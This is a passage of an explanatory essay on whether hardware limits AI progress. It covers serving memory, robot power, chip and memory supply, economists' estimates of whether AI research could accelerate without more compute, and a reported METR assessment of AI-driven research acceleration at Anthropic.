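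AI coding agents also add to the demand for chips. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher went from spending about $150 a day on them in June 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. At Nebius's price, $600 a day would rent five or six H100s around the clock.

### Serving many copies

When a company runs a finished model for many people, memory tends to run out before arithmetic does. The chips have to hold the model's parameters, and also the intermediate results that the model stores for every conversation. In GPT-3, each of the 96 layers stores two lists of 12,288 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, that is:

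2 × 12,288 × 96 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 megabytes per token

A conversation of 2,000 tokens would take up more than 9 gigabytes, so eight of them would nearly fill an H100 and leave no room for the model. Designers have greatly reduced the memory needed per token, to about half a megabyte in Llama 3.1 405B. But conversations have become much longer, especially those of agents that read files and web pages, and 100,000 tokens would still take about 50 gigabytes.

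The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do enough arithmetic for Mistral Large 4 to generate nearly 4 billion streams of text at once. If each H100-equivalent had 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, those chips could hold only about 30 million conversations of 100,000 tokens each for a model with Llama's design, even if they stored nothing else. Companies can move idle conversations to slower, cheaper memory, so the actual limit is higher.

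Rental prices also suggest that memory matters. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of faster memory. Its rent rose much more than the H100's during 2026. Some of the difference may come from which companies had chips to rent, but customers were willing to pay for something other than arithmetic speed.

### Robots

A robot that has to work without a reliable network connection must carry its computer and the power to run it. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s takes 630 watts. A walking robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery could run such a computer for about three hours if its motors used no power. The same battery would run a 20-watt brain for 100 hours. An electric car's battery is at least twenty times as large, so the limit matters much less for a self-driving car.

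Chip designers can save power by using less precise arithmetic. NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, draws at most 130 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers. Its 128 gigabytes of memory are too few for Mistral Large 4, which would need 525 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. Jetson Thor reads its memory at about 270 gigabytes a second, less than a tenth of an H100's rate, so a model with 52 billion active parameters could generate only about ten tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic.

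Electricity and memory limit such a robot, and adding more chips doesn't help because they would share the same battery. The robot can send its harder problems to a data centre and keep a small model on board for balance and quick reactions. That works in a warehouse with good wireless coverage but less well in a mine.

### How much new hardware is coming

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites Epoch AI's finding that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022, or more than tripled each year. If it grows at the same rate in 2026 as in 2025, it will gain about 40 million H100-equivalents, on top of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The additions would need about 25 gigawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, as much power as 27 sites of its size.

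The supply of memory is harder to expand quickly. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory in AI chips, and a new memory factory takes years to build. SK Hynix announced in October 2025 that customers had already booked all the memory it would make in 2026.

Chips also need buildings and power before they can run. Installing the chips takes three to six months. An existing site can expand quickly; Colossus 1 doubled its capacity in five months. A site that needs its own power plant or a new grid connection takes longer, so a shortage of electricity in one year results from decisions that companies and utilities made a year or more earlier.

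### Could better researchers make up for fewer chips?

If AI systems can do AI research, a company might speed up its progress without buying more chips. Some people expect this to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one in less time. Whether that could happen on a fixed stock of hardware depends partly on how easily research labour and computing can replace each other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between them.

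Suppose a company gets a thousand times as much research labour but no more computing for experiments. If the two count equally at the start, the standard formula gives these increases in useful research:

| Elasticity | Increase in useful research | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold | Clever researchers can largely make up for missing experiments |
| 1 | 32-fold | More labour always helps, but each addition helps less |
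| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold | Computing sets a ceiling, however much labour there is |
| 0 | None | Every idea needs its own fixed amount of computing |

A fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on research if the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is below 1. There is no ceiling if it is above 1.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If computing and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have responded by using far more computing per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

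Whitfill and Wu then replaced the amount of computing with the number of near-full-size experiments it was enough to run. They did this because researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models kept growing. Although a FLOP had become cheaper, the price of each of these experiments had risen faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

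The two results conflict because they define an experiment differently. The first is relevant if researchers can learn what matters from small runs, because cheaper computing then lets them learn more every year. The second is relevant if only large runs are informative.

Neither estimate is very solid. Whitfill and Wu had just 27 data points, one for each company in each year. They had no records of how much computing went on research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on the number of full-size experiments, and this assumption makes that number the same for every company and year. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing in another way. They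 describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which seems generous in this case.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would require. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion happens only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. But then human researchers could have set one off without AI, which they find fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

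### How strong the feedback is

Whitfill and Wu also contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which covers more of the process. In its main model, better algorithms usually make the next improvement harder to find, but they also make AI systems more capable and so more useful to researchers. Progress speeds up without extra people or chips if these two effects of a 1% improvement in algorithms together raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%.

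The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that an explosion need not follow, even if AI does all the research. Ideas may get harder to find faster than the researchers improve, or some other input may run short. Of the five inputs they list that could run short, three are hardware: computing for experiments, for running the AI researchers, and for training. The other two are training data and human labour for tasks that AI can't do.

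To see how close the industry was, they measured capability with Epoch AI's index. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From what engineers report about the help they get from AI, they put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the difference compounds:

1.09^14 ≈ 3.3

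1.15^14 ≈ 7.1

A year's progress would make research about 3.3 times as productive, but self-sustaining acceleration would require it to be about seven times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation rough and note that the 9% has been rising. The calculation does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that gets cheaper to run from AI that can take over more research tasks. Its author warns that the model leaves out shortages of computing power for training or experiments. Its conditions for an intelligence explosion therefore can't show that existing chips would be enough.

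### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and headcount, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this. It also saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months.

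METR says it is not confident in that last finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic was also buying computing power quickly, and its spending was reportedly set to double between the first and second quarters of 2026. A company may foresee no shortage because it expects more chips to arrive, so the finding does not show that progress would continue without them.

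METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

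The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent ordinary work.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the true share is below half. He points out that training computation is only part of what a developer uses. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments as well. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

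software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if research computing doubles too. The argument depends on how much Anthropic's research computing grew, but the gap is real, because training computation can grow steadily while experiments increase rapidly.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt employees' own estimates. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If that applied to all research labour, the formula implies that research would move nearly four times as fast even with no extra computing, about double what METR found. Either the employees overestimate how much the model helps them, or it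 helps with only some of the work, or limited computing slows research more than the formula assumes.

### Who thinks hardware is still the limit

Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. thezvi also sees no clear bottlenecks, though he allows that some could appear.

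Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He thinks the Anthropic result counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. He finds a more moderate view more plausible, that computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace, and the result doesn't test it. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also suggests that many improvements appear only in larger models, which the result doesn't rule out. If so, a company that couldn't build larger models would never discover those improvements.

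These writers are asking whether research can keep accelerating. Many of the older disagreements about hardware concern something else:

| Question | Hardware is not the limit | Hardware is still a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Could one existing machine run a human-level system, given the software? | Carlsmith thinks this more likely than not, and Byrnes thinks a gaming PC would probably do | Anyone who accepts the highest estimates for the brain |
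| Could such a system cost less than a worker? | By Carlsmith's best guess, the arithmetic already does | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give it a 16% chance by 2043 |
| Would more chips produce the missing software? | LeCun expects language models to fall short at any size | Sutton expects methods that use more computation to win |
| Could AI research speed up without more chips? | Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests that it could | Their second suggests that it could not, and Davidson expects a ceiling |
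| Could everyone who wants a copy have one? | Shiller thinks so, if a small model is enough | If each copy needs a brain's worth of computing, supply falls far short |

The answers to these questions can differ without contradicting each other. For example, Byrnes and LeCun could both be right, and so could Carlsmith and a company that can't buy enough chips to serve its customers.

Davidson and the people who expect an explosion within a year disagree about the same thing. The clearest test would be for a leading developer to stop adding chips for a year while its AI researchers kept working. No developer has tried this, and none has much reason to while computing is worth more to them than it costs.
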